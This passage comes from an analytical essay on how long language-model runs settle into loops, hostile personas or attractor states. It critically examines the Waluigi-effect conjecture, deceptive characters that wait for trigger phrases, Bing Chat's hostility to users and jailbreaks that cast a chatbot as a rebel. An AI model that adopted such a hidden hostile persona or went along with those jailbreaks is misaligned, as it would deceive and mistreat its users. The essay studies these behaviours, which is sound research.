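Training can change the probabilities themselves. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on artificially repeated sentences to make each repetition less likely than the last. Chen, Singh and colleagues paired each repeated tool call with the action the agent later took to escape the loop, and trained Qwen3-8B to prefer that action. The share of runs with a loop fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, while task success hardly changed. On the larger Qwen3-32B, task success rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

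Developers still need such measures. *Jais 3* (2026), the November report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes a training stage against "doom loops" for all six models, the largest of which has 375 billion parameters. Higher token limits don't seem to solve the problem. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026), two models with 26 and 31 billion parameters looped about as often with a limit of 8,000 tokens as with 4,000, on three prompts known to provoke loops.

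## The argument that a hidden bad character must win in the end

Nardo also raised the possibility that a polite chatbot might turn hostile and never turn back. This is more worrying than a model repeating one phrase forever, which is useless but seldom dangerous. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, Nardo's post of March 2023, argues that long conversations tend to end in hostility however well they begin. The argument treats a model as imitating several characters at once, where a character is a pattern of behaviour that the text so far might fit.

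### The conjecture

Nardo's example is a chatbot named Bob. In the prompt, Bob agrees that croissants are terrible and calls a full English the only breakfast for a patriot. Someone who read this dialogue on the first page of a novel might think that Bob sincerely hates croissants, or that he is secretly a rebel living under a breakfast tyranny and will lead the uprising by the end of the book.

According to Nardo, the model allows for both. It gives each character a posterior weight, which is its share of belief after the text so far, and mixes their predictions in proportion. If the pretender has weight w, the probability that the next token is x is

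(1 − w) × p(x | sincere character, text so far) + w × p(x | pretender, text so far).

Each new token then updates w by Bayes' rule. Nardo calls the sincere character a "luigi" and the pretender a "waluigi", after Nintendo's Luigi and his rival.

Nardo expected the pretender to have a substantial weight for three reasons. Texts that state a rule often go on to show somebody breaking it. Stories usually pair a protagonist with an antagonist. And it takes a lot of information to specify a character's traits, but very little to reverse them, so a developer who has specified a good character has nearly specified its opposite. These reasons support what Nardo calls the Waluigi effect, where training a model to have some property makes the opposite property easier to bring out.

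The claim about long conversations is a separate conjecture, and it needs further steps:

- The model mixes a good character with one that only pretends to be good.
- One bad act rules out the good character, which would never do such a thing.
- No good act rules out the pretender, because pretending consists of good acts.
- Every step brings some chance of a bad act, so a long enough conversation ends with the bad character in sole possession.

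Nardo linked the asymmetry between good and bad acts to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence one source's output gives, on average, against another source. Suppose the good character always writes A, while the bad one writes A or B with equal probability. A single B is then infinitely strong evidence against the good character, while a single A is evidence of strength ln 2, or about 0.69, against the bad one. The conjecture is right that no single good act rules out the pretender, but it doesn't account for the evidence against the pretender that accumulates over a long series of good acts.

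### The conversations with Bing Chat

Nardo's main evidence came from Microsoft's Bing Chat, which had recently become notorious for arguing with its users. Nardo pointed to a list of these arguments, including one that began with a question about cinema times for *Avatar*. In the examples, the chatbot went from polite to rude and never back, as the conjecture predicts.

But this was a list of Bing behaving badly, so it was less likely to include conversations in which the chatbot apologised and carried on normally. One reader, who had never seen a chatbot turn in this way, suspected that the short examples were cherry-picked. To estimate how often a hostile chatbot recovers, we would need a sample of conversations that nobody had chosen for their endings. Even in that sample, recoveries might be rare only because people stop talking to a chatbot that has insulted them.

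Nardo also cited jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to break its developer's rules. Many of them address the chatbot as a rebel or a prisoner, and Nardo wrote a successful one on this principle. This supports the idea that a user who wants a bad character can easily get one, but it doesn't show that a conversation will drift toward one when the user isn't seeking it.

### What unlimited memory implies

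One reader objected that a chance of something at every step doesn't make it certain to happen, because each good step also makes the bad character less likely. Another put the objection into the toy model of As and Bs above, with each character starting at a weight of one half. If the model remembers the whole text, the numbers develop as follows:

| As so far, and no B | Weight of the bad character | Chance that the next token is B | Share of runs that get this far |
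| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 100% |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 75% |
| 2 | 1/5 | 1/10 | 62.5% |
| 5 | 1/33 | 1/66 | 51.6% |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | 1/2,050 | 50.05% |
| 20 | 1/1,048,577 | about 1 in 2.1 million | 50.00005% |

After n As, the odds are 2^n to 1 in favour of the good character. A B is still possible at every step, but its probabilities over all steps add up to a finite number, so half of all runs never contain one. The previous section described this kind of case, where the chance of exit shrinks with each step.

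The result doesn't depend on the details of the table, because the posterior weight is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. At the start, for example, the next token is A with probability 3/4, which lowers the bad character's weight to 1/3, and B with probability 1/4, which raises it to 1. The expected weight is then 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2, the same as before. In the long run the weight goes to 0 or 1, and since its average stays at 1/2, it must go to 1 in exactly half of the runs. If the bad character had started with a weight of 10%, its weight would go to 1 in 10% of them.

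So a model with perfect memory that updates by Bayes' rule and samples at temperature 1 has no bias towards either character, and the prior weights set the odds of each ending. Nardo replied that the objector might well be right about the mathematics, and that "attractor" was perhaps the wrong technical word. Nardo had meant that the good character's weight grows slowly and reversibly, while the bad character's can jump to 100% in one token and stay there.

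### What a finite window changes

Other readers defended the conjecture by pointing out that real models have limited memory. With a context window of ten tokens, the evidence for the good character stops accumulating after ten As, so the bad character's weight never falls below 1/1,025 and the chance of a B never falls below 1/2,050.

One of these readers also assumed that a bad character who has written one B will write only Bs from then on, since pretending no longer has any point. Every run must then end in an endless string of Bs. Starting from a window of ten As, a run takes 2,050 steps on average to reach that string. With a window of 20 tokens it takes about 2.1 million, and each further token doubles the average.

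The calculation assumes that a model whose window holds ten As treats them as the first ten tokens of a text, but the model may not learn to do this. Suppose the training documents are 1,000 tokens long and the model learns from windows taken from anywhere in them. Pretenders usually reveal themselves within a few tokens, so nearly all windows of ten As come from documents that stay good to the end. A model that matched these documents would follow ten As with a B only about once in a million steps. The run would still end badly, but only after about a thousand times the length of a training document.

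### Whether bad conduct is one-way

In the original toy model, the bad character tosses a fair coin for every token, whatever it has already written, so a B doesn't have to lead to more Bs. If we keep that rule and the window of ten, the run no longer has a final state.

Once a B appears, the bad character's weight rises to 1 and stays there as long as a B is in the window. During this time each token is A or B with equal probability. The good character returns when ten As come up in a row, which takes 2 + 4 + 8 + ... + 1,024 = 2,046 tokens on average. The window then contains only As, so the bad character's weight falls back to 1/1,025.

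A run therefore alternates between windows of ten As, which last 2,050 steps on average, and spells away from them, which last 2,046. The share of time spent on windows of ten As is 2,050/4,096, or 50.05%. Over the whole run, the good character's average weight is exactly one half, which was its prior. The prior thus comes back as a share of time within each run, where with unlimited memory it was a share of runs. (The result for a model that matches its source, from the section on training, gives the same figure without any counting. Here the source tosses a coin once to decide whether to write only As for ever or to toss a coin for every token.)

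Someone who looked at many runs at a single moment couldn't tell the two cases apart, because in both, 50.05% of the runs would show ten As in a row at any step from the tenth onwards. They would have to follow one run for thousands of steps to see the difference.

These figures are for temperature 1. Other sampling rules can change the outcome completely, as further calculations on the same invented characters show. The waiting times in the last column start from a window of ten As:

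| Sampling rule | If A can follow B: share of time on windows of ten As | If only B can follow B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature 1 | 50% | All runs end in B, after about 2,050 steps |
| Temperature 0.5 | 99.95% | All runs end in B, after about 4.2 million steps |
| Temperature 2 | 2% | All runs end in B, after about 46 steps |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 100% in the end | 47% of runs end in B and 53% in A |

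A low temperature makes an unlikely B much rarer but has no effect when A and B are equally likely, so it lengthens only the good spells. Top-p sampling removes B altogether once the window contains only As. If A can follow B, the good character must then win in the end.

The conjecture therefore depends on whether bad conduct is irreversible in the distribution the model has learned. In Nardo's later toy chain, which has a friendly and an unfriendly token, every run ends with a window full of unfriendly tokens. Full sampling rules out such strict absorption, as the previous section explained, but a return to good conduct could still take a very long time.

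Readers mostly argued about this by appealing to fiction. One said that a good character in a story is more likely to turn out to be a villain than a villain is to turn good. Another thought that the model's weight on the good character might level off at, say, 80%, and that one villainous line would then raise the bad character's weight to 95%. Stories in which a character goes from good to bad and back to good are rarer. The same reader noted that forgetting helps here too, because once the original lapse has dropped out of the context window, the text only has to fit a story in which a bad character becomes good, and those are more common.

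If recoveries are possible, even rarely, bad conduct is no longer permanent. If they are ten times rarer than lapses, the long-run share of bad conduct is still 91%, as in the earlier two-state example. Estimating the two rates would require data on real conversations, and stories may be a poor guide to a chatbot trained extensively on how an assistant behaves.

Nardo eventually settled on the weaker claim that a finite context window biases a model towards characters that a short text can establish, and so towards bad ones. But Nardo wrote that "the waluigi transitions aren't inevitable", because a run might first fall into some other near-absorbing set, such as repeating one word endlessly.

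### Characters that give nothing away

Nardo also answered the toy model by arguing that training would already have removed a character that misbehaves half the time, because it is easy to detect. The remaining bad characters would be deceptive from the beginning, each waiting for its own trigger phrase.

Patience does make a hidden character harder to rule out, but it also delays the bad act. Suppose the window holds 1,000 steps, the two characters start with equal weight, and the bad one's first bad act is irreversible. The wait then depends on how often the bad character slips:

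| Chance of a bad act per step | Bad character's weight after 1,000 good steps | Average wait from then on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.004% | 2.3 million steps |
| 0.1% | 27% | 3,700 steps |
| 0.01% | 48% | 21,000 steps |

The wait is shortest when the bad character slips about once per window. A character that slips more often soon loses nearly all its weight, while one that slips less often keeps its weight but its slips are rare. With unlimited memory, the bad character would win in half of the runs in all three cases.

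The case is different if the bad character waits for a trigger phrase. Until the phrase appears, the two characters write the same text, so good conduct is no evidence of sincerity and the weights stay at one half. When it appears, the run turns bad with probability one half. If the run stays good, that is very strong evidence that the character was sincere. A model with unlimited memory keeps this evidence, so only the first trigger matters. But if the phrase appears every 5,000 steps and the window holds 1,000, the evidence from each trigger is gone before the next. Each trigger then turns the run bad with probability one half, and fewer than 1% of runs survive seven of them.

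This is the best case for the conjecture, because a longer window doesn't help unless it contains a trigger. It still assumes that the bad act is irreversible and that the model reaches the trigger, which in a closed loop means the model must write the trigger phrase itself.

Nardo also argued that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the form of post-training that favours replies people score highly, can't remove deceptive characters and may make the problem worse. A deceptive character gives the same replies as a good one while people are watching, so it earns the same scores. Nardo compared the training to removing the badly behaved characters from a population of a thousand.

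A reader asked how the training would strengthen deceptive characters relative to good ones if both earn the same reward. Suppose the thousand characters include 700 good, 200 openly bad and 100 deceptive ones. Removing the openly bad ones raises the deceptive share from 10% to 12.5%, but there are still seven good characters for every deceptive one, and the total share of bad characters falls from 30% to 12.5%. This training would neither solve the problem of deception nor make it worse. It would make it worse only if deception scored higher than sincerity, for example because the training rewarded replies that only look honest.

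### Whether any character is good for ever

The objection based on unlimited memory gives half of the initial weight to a character that never writes B. Another reader doubted that a language model has any such character. The model might instead assign probabilities to what comes next after each text, without giving any weight to "good for ever" as a single hypothesis.

Suppose the model mixes characters that write B at every possible rate between 0 and 1, with all rates equally likely at first, so that no single rate, including zero, has any weight of its own. After n As in a row, the chance that the next token is B is 1/(n + 2), by Laplace's rule of succession. As with the 1/n exits in the previous section, these chances shrink too slowly for a run to avoid B forever. A B is therefore certain to appear eventually, even though the model uses the whole history and updates perfectly.

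But the first B does not mean that the bad character has won. If it comes after 99 As, the chance that the next token is also B is only about 2%. The model's predictions now fit a character who does wrong once in a while. Nardo's conjecture requires lasting bad conduct to be certain, and this does not follow from the certainty of a single bad act.

Training text can't show whether "good for ever" has positive weight, because every document ends. Two models could agree closely on all texts of the lengths found in training even if only one of them gives "good for ever" positive weight.

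### Which characters the model contains

So far, the person who invented the example has chosen the characters. A real model outputs only probabilities for the next token, which can be written as a mixture of characters in many ways. Nardo called this the preferred decomposition problem and admitted in the discussion of the original post that, without a solution, the theory is ill-defined, arbitrary or trivial.

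Nardo gives the example of a model that continues a text about 100 coin tosses. Suppose it gives extra probability to all heads and to all tails, and spreads the rest evenly over every sequence. One natural reading is that the model contains three characters: a fair coin with a weight of 90%, and two coins with 5% each, one that always lands heads and one that always lands tails. The model could equally be described as containing a single character that produces the whole distribution, or a separate character for each of the 2^100 possible sequences. All three descriptions make identical predictions about the tosses.

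The descriptions disagree about what happens to the characters. With a single character, the weight is always 1, so nothing can collapse. With one character per sequence, every toss eliminates all the characters that predicted the other side, and the last toss leaves exactly one. A statement such as "the good character has vanished" therefore depends on the chosen description as much as on the model. With unlimited memory and sampling at temperature 1, the weights are martingales under any fixed description, so the martingale property can't show which description is right.

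Nardo considered choosing whichever description is most useful to people. If a model writes a dialogue between Caesar and Cicero, a historian of Rome may be the best person to predict it, and that would justify saying the model contains a Caesar and a Cicero. Nardo thought this advice sound but wanted a criterion based on the model's structure, and compared the problem to that of splitting a state into separate branches in quantum mechanics.

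A good character can also have more than one opposite. In an example from a later reply to Nardo, the opposite of a therapist might be a client, who isn't dangerous, or somebody who secretly damages the patient's mental health.

A model might combine its characters by multiplying their probabilities rather than averaging them. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) raise each character's probabilities to a power equal to its weight, multiply them, and rescale the results to sum to one. They point out that adding up raw scores before a softmax, as neural networks do, has the same effect. The choice matters for rare acts, because under multiplication a character that strongly opposes an act can come close to vetoing it. If a good character gives B a probability of 0.1% and an equally weighted bad one gives it 50%, averaging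 gives about 25%, while the multiplicative rule gives about 3%.

Within this framework, Lee and colleagues prove versions of Nardo's effect. They show that eliciting a benevolent character induces an antagonistic counterpart, and that, for small changes, bringing out the bad character in order to suppress it reduces misalignment more than only reinforcing the good one. These theorems about a mathematical model describe how characters combine at a single step, and they do not imply that one character takes over during a long run.

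The window chain's transition matrix contains no characters, only the model's next-token probabilities, which determine whether the model can return to good conduct after behaving badly. Characters are useful if they help someone guess these probabilities without measuring them, and they do so only if the model's earlier text changes the probabilities roughly as Bayes' rule requires.

### Whether models update as Bayesians

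Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this with simulated coin tosses. They gave a model the results of 50 tosses and had it generate more. Since the order of tosses doesn't matter, a Bayesian should on average make the same forecast for a distant toss as for the next one. Most of the models passed on continuations of 25 tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception, but more of them drifted on continuations of 100. In a similar task with numbers from a bell curve, every model in the main comparison except GPT-3.5 failed even on short continuations.

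Falck and colleagues suggest that long runs are harder because small lapses accumulate. A model with a 1% chance per step of departing from Bayesian behaviour has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps.

Their test works better for coins than for characters whose behaviour can change. In the version of the toy model where only B can follow B, the probability that a perfect Bayesian gives to B rises from 25% for the first token to nearly 50% for distant ones. The Bayesian would fail the test, even though the weights it gives the two characters are martingales. The failures on coins are still informative, because the order of the flips doesn't matter.

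Models may also forget evidence long before it leaves the context window. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave small models 100 coin flips and found that their forecasts broadly followed Bayes' rule if older flips counted for less. In the best fit, each new flip multiplied the weight of earlier flips by a constant, which ranged from 0.31 to 0.91. The models' effective memory was therefore between about 1.5 and 11 flips.

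If evidence about characters faded in the same way, the bad character's weight would stop falling early, however long the window was. In the toy model, a constant of 0.88, the value for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, would keep the weight above about 1 in 335. This could explain what puzzled one of Nardo's readers, who remembered chatbots turning bad sooner than their window sizes would suggest. But the coin in this experiment changed its bias halfway through, from 75% heads to 25%, and it makes sense to forget old flips when a coin can change. A model might keep evidence about a stable character for longer.

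The experiment closest to Nardo's argument used personas. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, filled the context with up to 128 questions and answers in the style of a persona, such as a psychopath or a narcissist. They then measured how likely Llama 3.1 8B was to answer the next question in the same style. They modelled the log odds in favour of the persona as

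b + γN^(1−α),

where N is the number of examples, b reflects the prior and α measures how far later examples count for less than earlier ones. A further term covered direct changes to the network's internal activity. The formula predicted the model's behaviour on held-out data with a correlation of 0.98.

Bigelow and colleagues' results support the idea that a model assigns weights to possible characters, but they count against the claim that one bad act is decisive. Behaviour changed slowly over the first examples, then quickly, and then levelled off. A single psychopathic answer changed the odds of the psychopathic persona by a limited amount, so further good answers could presumably change them back. Bigelow and colleagues tested only examples that pointed towards the persona, so they didn't measure whether good answers reverse the change. They also supplied the examples themselves rather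 than using the model's own output.

The reduced effect of later examples matters for good characters too. If a model undercounts its own good conduct, the prior no longer sets the odds, even with unlimited memory. Here is how often a B would ever appear in the toy model, if the model misjudged the strength of a run of As:

| How n As count as evidence | Share of runs in which B ever appears |
| --- | --- |
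| As the square root of n | 86% |
| As n, which is correct | 50% |
| As 2n | 35% |

Both kinds of error occur in practice. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed 100 coin flips, one at a time, to seven open models (3 to 70 billion parameters). The models' forecasts usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often became too confident. However, *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared models with only pre-training from five families, and found that the larger and more capable ones updated more consistently with the theorem.

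Samanta and colleagues also found that taking part in a conversation changes how a model uses evidence. They gave models accounts of personal disputes, either as text to read or as messages from a simulated user. When the models replied to the user along the way, they were persistently biased in the user's favour, but not when they only read the same evidence. A model that is well calibrated in a passive test may therefore be poorly calibrated in a long dialogue.

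Some departures from Bayes' rule seem to be temporary. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the context. Its average probabilities drifted for about five answers and then settled. A stable average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it.

Even a short drift can change the outcome. On a test of common sense, Kim and colleagues found that the answer favoured in these long sequences was right 50% of the time, against 78% when the model answered once in the ordinary way. The unusual instructions for producing a sequence may explain some of the difference. Starting each sequence with five answers that the model had given separately brought accuracy back to 78%.

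*Martingale Score* (2025) offers a measure that could test Nardo's conjecture more directly. It checks whether a model's current belief predicts the direction of its next change in belief, which should be impossible for a Bayesian. A researcher could estimate the weight of a hostile character at each turn of many long conversations and apply the same check. If a high weight tended to rise further, it would be increasing faster than the evidence justified. The same data would show how often the weight fell back.

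## Whether the opening decides the ending

In the toy model of the hidden bad character, the prior weight appeared either as a share of runs or as a share of time, depending on the extent of the model's memory. Similarly, the opening of a conversation has a permanent effect if runs can end in different recurrent classes, because it sets the chance of each ending. If the chain is ergodic, the opening affects only the earlier part of a run, and its influence fades at the mixing rate.

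A short experiment may not distinguish the two. Take two invented models that can be either formal or casual. The first switches with a probability of 0.1% on each turn, and the opening determines how it starts. The second never switches, but one opening makes it formal with probability 98% and the other with probability 2%. Here is the difference that the opening makes to the chance of a formal reply:

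| Turn | Model that can switch | Model that never switches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 96 points | 96 points |
| 100 | 82 points | 96 points |
| 1,000 | 14 points | 96 points |
| 5,000 | less than 0.01 points | 96 points |

To tell whether the opening's effect fades or is permanent, researchers can hold the model, instructions and sampling rule fixed, vary the opening, and compare where the runs end. They need several runs from each opening, because two runs with the same opening can end differently by chance. If different openings still lead to different mixtures of endings, researchers need to extend the runs. If the difference shrinks as the runs get longer, they can use it to estimate the mixing rate, while a constant difference suggests a permanent effect. If the mixtures agree, the opening has stopped mattering by that point, but this conclusion applies only to the openings they tried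 and the features they measured.

### Rephrasing and translation

Geng and colleagues came close to this design with rephrasing experiments in which a model sees only the latest version of a sentence. They started from 450 opening sentences from books, film scripts and BBC news, and ran each chain of rephrasings for 50 rounds. Under greedy decoding, most chains soon reached a fixed sentence or a short cycle. Starting from "We begin with a prologue", Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "begin" and "start", while Llama 3.1 8B alternated between a story that "commences" with a prologue and a narrative that "begins" with one.

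The model determined the wording of these cycles, and the opening determined their subject. Greedy decoding is almost deterministic, so each opening leads to one cycle with a probability close to 1. This is the simplest case of permanent dependence on the opening, because the chain can't leave the cycle once it enters.

Sampling gave more variety. At temperature 0.7 with top-p 0.9, GPT-4o-mini wrote an average of 24 to 31 different sentences in 50 rounds, depending on the source. Longer openings tended to produce more. The correlation between opening length and the number of distinct sentences was 0.64 for books, so length accounts for about 41% of the variation. The correlation was only 0.39 for news and 0.23 for film scripts, and it was slightly negative for Llama's greedy chains on film scripts. A longer sentence has more words to change, so the opening affects how much a chain can vary.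 The correlation doesn't show which sentences a chain will produce most often in the long run, or whether the effect of length would fade.

Fifty rounds were too few to show where the sampled chains settle. When Geng and colleagues extended them to 500 rounds, between 66% and 76% of chains were still producing new sentences in the last 50, and only 5% to 11% were down to three sentences or fewer. Exact repetition becomes rarer as the text gets longer. Chains that rephrased whole paragraphs seldom repeated a paragraph, although they often repeated individual sentences.

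They then fitted a small chain to the first half of each long run, with one state for each sentence that the run visited at least five times and one for all other sentences. The fitted stationary distribution predicted the second half of the run less accurately than the sentence frequencies from the first half did. Geng and colleagues conclude that the runs had not reached a stationary regime. Yet the fitted chains have second eigenvalues of about 0.6 to 0.7, which would shrink the influence of the start to 1% in roughly 9 to 13 rounds. One possible reason for the mismatch is that the catch-all state gives many different sentences the same transition probabilities.

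*Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found looser cycles over 15 rounds of paraphrasing, with each version resembling the one from two rounds earlier. The paper measures this resemblance as 1 minus the average normalized edit distance between versions two rounds apart, so exact repetition scores 1. On English sentences, Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86.

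They generated ten candidates in each round and kept the most probable, which is closer to greedy decoding than to ordinary sampling. Choosing one of the ten at random weakened the cycle. Keeping the most probable candidate therefore probably explains part of the difference from the sampled chains of Geng and colleagues, which kept producing new sentences.

Paraphrasing tends to produce two-step cycles because it is reversible. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B. Translating a text into another language and back gave similar cycles. When Wang and colleagues showed the model both the current version and the previous one, and asked for something different from either, the cycle grew to three steps.

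The cycles were hard to disrupt. Replacing 5% of the text with synonyms after every round lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, though swapping words around lowered it to 0.62. The cycles also persisted under random changes of prompt and rotation among four models. In dynamical systems theory, an attractor is a pattern that nearby paths return to, and these tests support using the word here. But an attractor can be stable against small disturbances and still depend on the opening. Sentences about the filibuster and about a prologue lead to different cycles because paraphrasing is supposed to preserve meaning. The chain therefore has something like a separate near-absorbing set for each meaning, and the opening determines which one it enters.

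### A hundred starting words

Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, gave a model a word whose letters add up to 100, counting A as 1 and Z as 26, and asked for another such word. The model therefore had to preserve only the sum from the opening word. They started 100 chains of ten steps from common words, rare words and nonsense strings such as TTTTT. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 of the chains reached ATTITUDE, in 2.3 steps on average. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 99 reached it, usually in one step.

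The opening therefore seems to lose its influence almost at once. But only 15.7% of Claude's answers in these chains were valid, and the long-run behaviour depends on what the program does with the rest. In a larger sample, Claude found a valid new word in only 62 of 3,542 attempts from ATTITUDE. The three words it found (PERSONAL, PROBLEM and DISCIPLINE) then led back to ATTITUDE every time. Two rules for failed attempts give different chains, as a calculation from these counts shows:

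- If the chain stays where it is after a failure, it spends about 98% of its time on ATTITUDE, and the opening soon stops mattering.
- If the program tries again until it gets a valid new word, ATTITUDE comes up on every second step for ever. The opening then has a permanent effect on whether those are the odd steps or the even ones.

The second chain has a single recurrent class but is periodic, like the Ehrenfest urns. Checking only whether a run ever reaches ATTITUDE would show no difference between the two rules.

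GPT-5 nano behaved quite differently. It produced 645 valid words in about 20,000 attempts, and 630 of these could reach one another through moves that Song and colleagues observed. From this they infer that the stationary distribution is unique and doesn't depend on the starting word. They class the other 15 words as transient, but they never used them as starting points, so we can't tell from the data whether the model would return from them.

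The main claim of the paper is that such chains approximately satisfy detailed balance. This means that, in the stationary distribution, the chain moves from any state f to any state g as often as it moves from g to f:

π(f) × P(g | f) = π(g) × P(f | g).

One can then assign each state a height, so that the chain is more likely to move downhill than back up. Song and colleagues fitted such heights and compared them with the measured ratios of forward and backward moves. The correlation was 0.77 for GPT-5 nano's words, compared with 0.90 for simulated data with detailed balance built in and 0.15 for data with random destinations.

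Detailed balance is a poor guide to how long the opening matters. Every two-state chain satisfies it exactly, including the earlier example of a model that is either careful or careless, where the opening would matter for hundreds of thousands of turns.

### Models talking to themselves

When two copies of a model talk to each other, the opening usually stays in the context window, so losing it can't explain a change of subject. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on pre-release tests of the model, describes 200 such conversations of 30 turns each, with no set task. They tended to move towards consciousness, then towards spiritual themes and gratitude, and some ended in poetic fragments and emoji. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it emerged without intentional training.

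The system card suggests that conversations can develop in the same direction and still end quite differently. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) puts the share that went through the whole progression at more than 90%. But the most common emoji appeared in 65.5% of the transcripts, folded hands in 42.5% and the spiral in 16.5%. One transcript contained 2,725 spirals, about nine-tenths of the total for all 200 transcripts.

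A different kind of opening made this ending less common but did not prevent it. Anthropic ran automated tests that gave Claude a task or a role, sometimes a harmful one, and found that about 13% of conversations reached the same state within 50 turns. One began with plans for a criminal network and ended with Buddhist phrases. Rodriguez also reports that initially adversarial exchanges could end this way, in an introduction to an interview with Kyle Fish, who studied these conversations at Anthropic. We can't tell from the 13% whether the opening affected where conversations ended or only how long they took to get there, because the rest might have reached the same state later or settled somewhere else for good.

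In *Claude Finds God*, the interviewer of Bowman and Fish describes the process as some sort of feedback loop. Ko and Geiping cite the blogger Scott Alexander's version, in which each copy returns a slightly stronger form of the other's positive tendencies. If each reply were 10% more effusive than the last (an invented figure), the thirtieth would be about 17 times as effusive as the opening. A tendency too weak to notice in one reply could therefore dominate a long exchange.

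The ending also depends on whether the model can end the conversation. When Anthropic let Claude end conversations, Claude ended those with itself at turn 7 on average. The 30-turn experiment removed that option. A closed loop can therefore show what state a model reaches when it must keep talking, but the model may seldom reach that state when it can leave.

Anthropic repeated the experiment with later models. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarises the comparison of their endings in the April 2026 system card for *Claude Mythos Preview*. Claude Opus 4.1 reached the bliss state in 32% of conversations. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in exchanges of emoji in about 57% to 66% of conversations. About 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations ended in a coherent but circular discussion of being unable to finish. The typical ending therefore varied between models, even within one company's products.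 To measure the effect of the opening, researchers would have to vary it for each model separately.

### Debates between different models

Ko and Geiping varied both the opening and the model in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, with one side supporting a proposition and the other opposing it. Some debates used the same model on both sides, which they call self-play, and others used two different models. They converted every reply into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for texts with similar content or style, and compared the final replies.

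Ko and Geiping report that the self-play endpoints form a separate cluster for each model. To score the separation, they take the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model, then divide it by the average squared distance of the first model's endpoints from their centre. They take values above 1 as evidence of separation, and the scores range from 1.50 for Nvidia's Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash.

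This threshold is too low. Expanding the squares shows that the score for model A, with B as its nearest neighbour, is always

1 + (spread of B + squared distance between the two centres) / (spread of A).

The score doesn't show whether the clusters overlap. It can't fall below 1, and if two models' endpoints were equally likely to be at −1 or +1 on a line, their clusters would coincide completely and both models would score 2. Four of the eight models in the study score less than 2. A low score doesn't prove that clusters overlap either, because in 384 dimensions two groups can be easy to tell apart even if their centres are close compared with their overall spread.

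Models do seem to develop their own styles as a debate goes on, but the better evidence for this comes from other results in the study. The models' average paths began in a shared region and moved apart over the 20 turns. When Ko and Geiping repeated some of the debates with three random seeds, the runs returned to similar regions. The general pattern also held when they replaced the opposing roles with neutral ones.

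This doesn't show that the opening has stopped mattering, because Ko and Geiping subtracted the average embedding for each topic before comparing the models, which removes most of the topic's own effect. If debates about the minimum wage always ended on the minimum wage and debates about zoos always ended on zoos, the opening would completely determine the subject, but the endpoints could still cluster by model after the subtraction. Subtracting the average is reasonable for studying style, but the comparison can't show whether the ending still depends on the opening subject.

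A cluster at turn 20 does not establish that the process is stationary, because the paths could still be moving. Researchers would need to check that the distribution of replies at turn 40 or 200 is the same as at turn 20. Even an unchanged distribution could be temporary, such as the quasi-stationary distribution of runs that stay in a region for a long time before leaving. To show that a region is hard to leave, researchers would have to follow runs after they enter it and count exits. Showing that the region is strictly absorbing would require an argument that the probability of leaving is exactly zero, because no number of runs without an exit can rule out a rare one.

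A region of the embedding also has the same weakness as a behaviour label when used as a state, because two debates could reach the same region after different arguments and then continue differently.

When different models debated, their endpoints were on average 23.6% closer together than those of the same two models in self-play. Pairs ranged from 68% closer, for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, to slightly farther apart, for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash. Some of this closeness may arise because debating models respond to the same conversation, while the self-play endpoints come from separate conversations.

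To see which model moved more, Ko and Geiping drew a line from each model's self-play endpoint to its partner's. A pull of 0 means the model stayed at its own end of the line, and 1 means it moved all the way to its partner's. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average pull, at 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano the highest, at 0.67.

These figures probably overstate the partner's influence. The same self-play endpoint is both the start of the movement and one end of the line, so if it happens to lie far out in one direction, an ordinary second run will look like a move towards the partner. If all endpoints were independent draws from the same distribution, the average pull would be exactly one half, even though neither model had influenced the other. The repeated runs suggest that real endpoints vary less than that, but Ko and Geiping repeated only some of the debates.

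The evidence from the models' behavior doesn't have this flaw. A separate model scored each reply for traits such as flattery and agreement. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than the others did, and its partners did so more than they had in self-play. Partners of GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 became more flattering. If these effects persist, the choice of partner is part of the starting conditions, just as the first message is.

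Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to drift towards neutral views on the topic whichever side they were on, while Grok stayed strongly supportive. Two models' writing could therefore become similar even though they still disagreed.

### Single tokens that decide an answer

The opening includes the model's own early tokens as well as the prompt, and these tokens can also decide the ending. Researchers can measure their effect by restarting the text from each token many times. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024). They took one greedy answer to each question and, at each token, tried every alternative with a probability of at least 5%. They sampled 30 continuations from each alternative and recorded the final answers.

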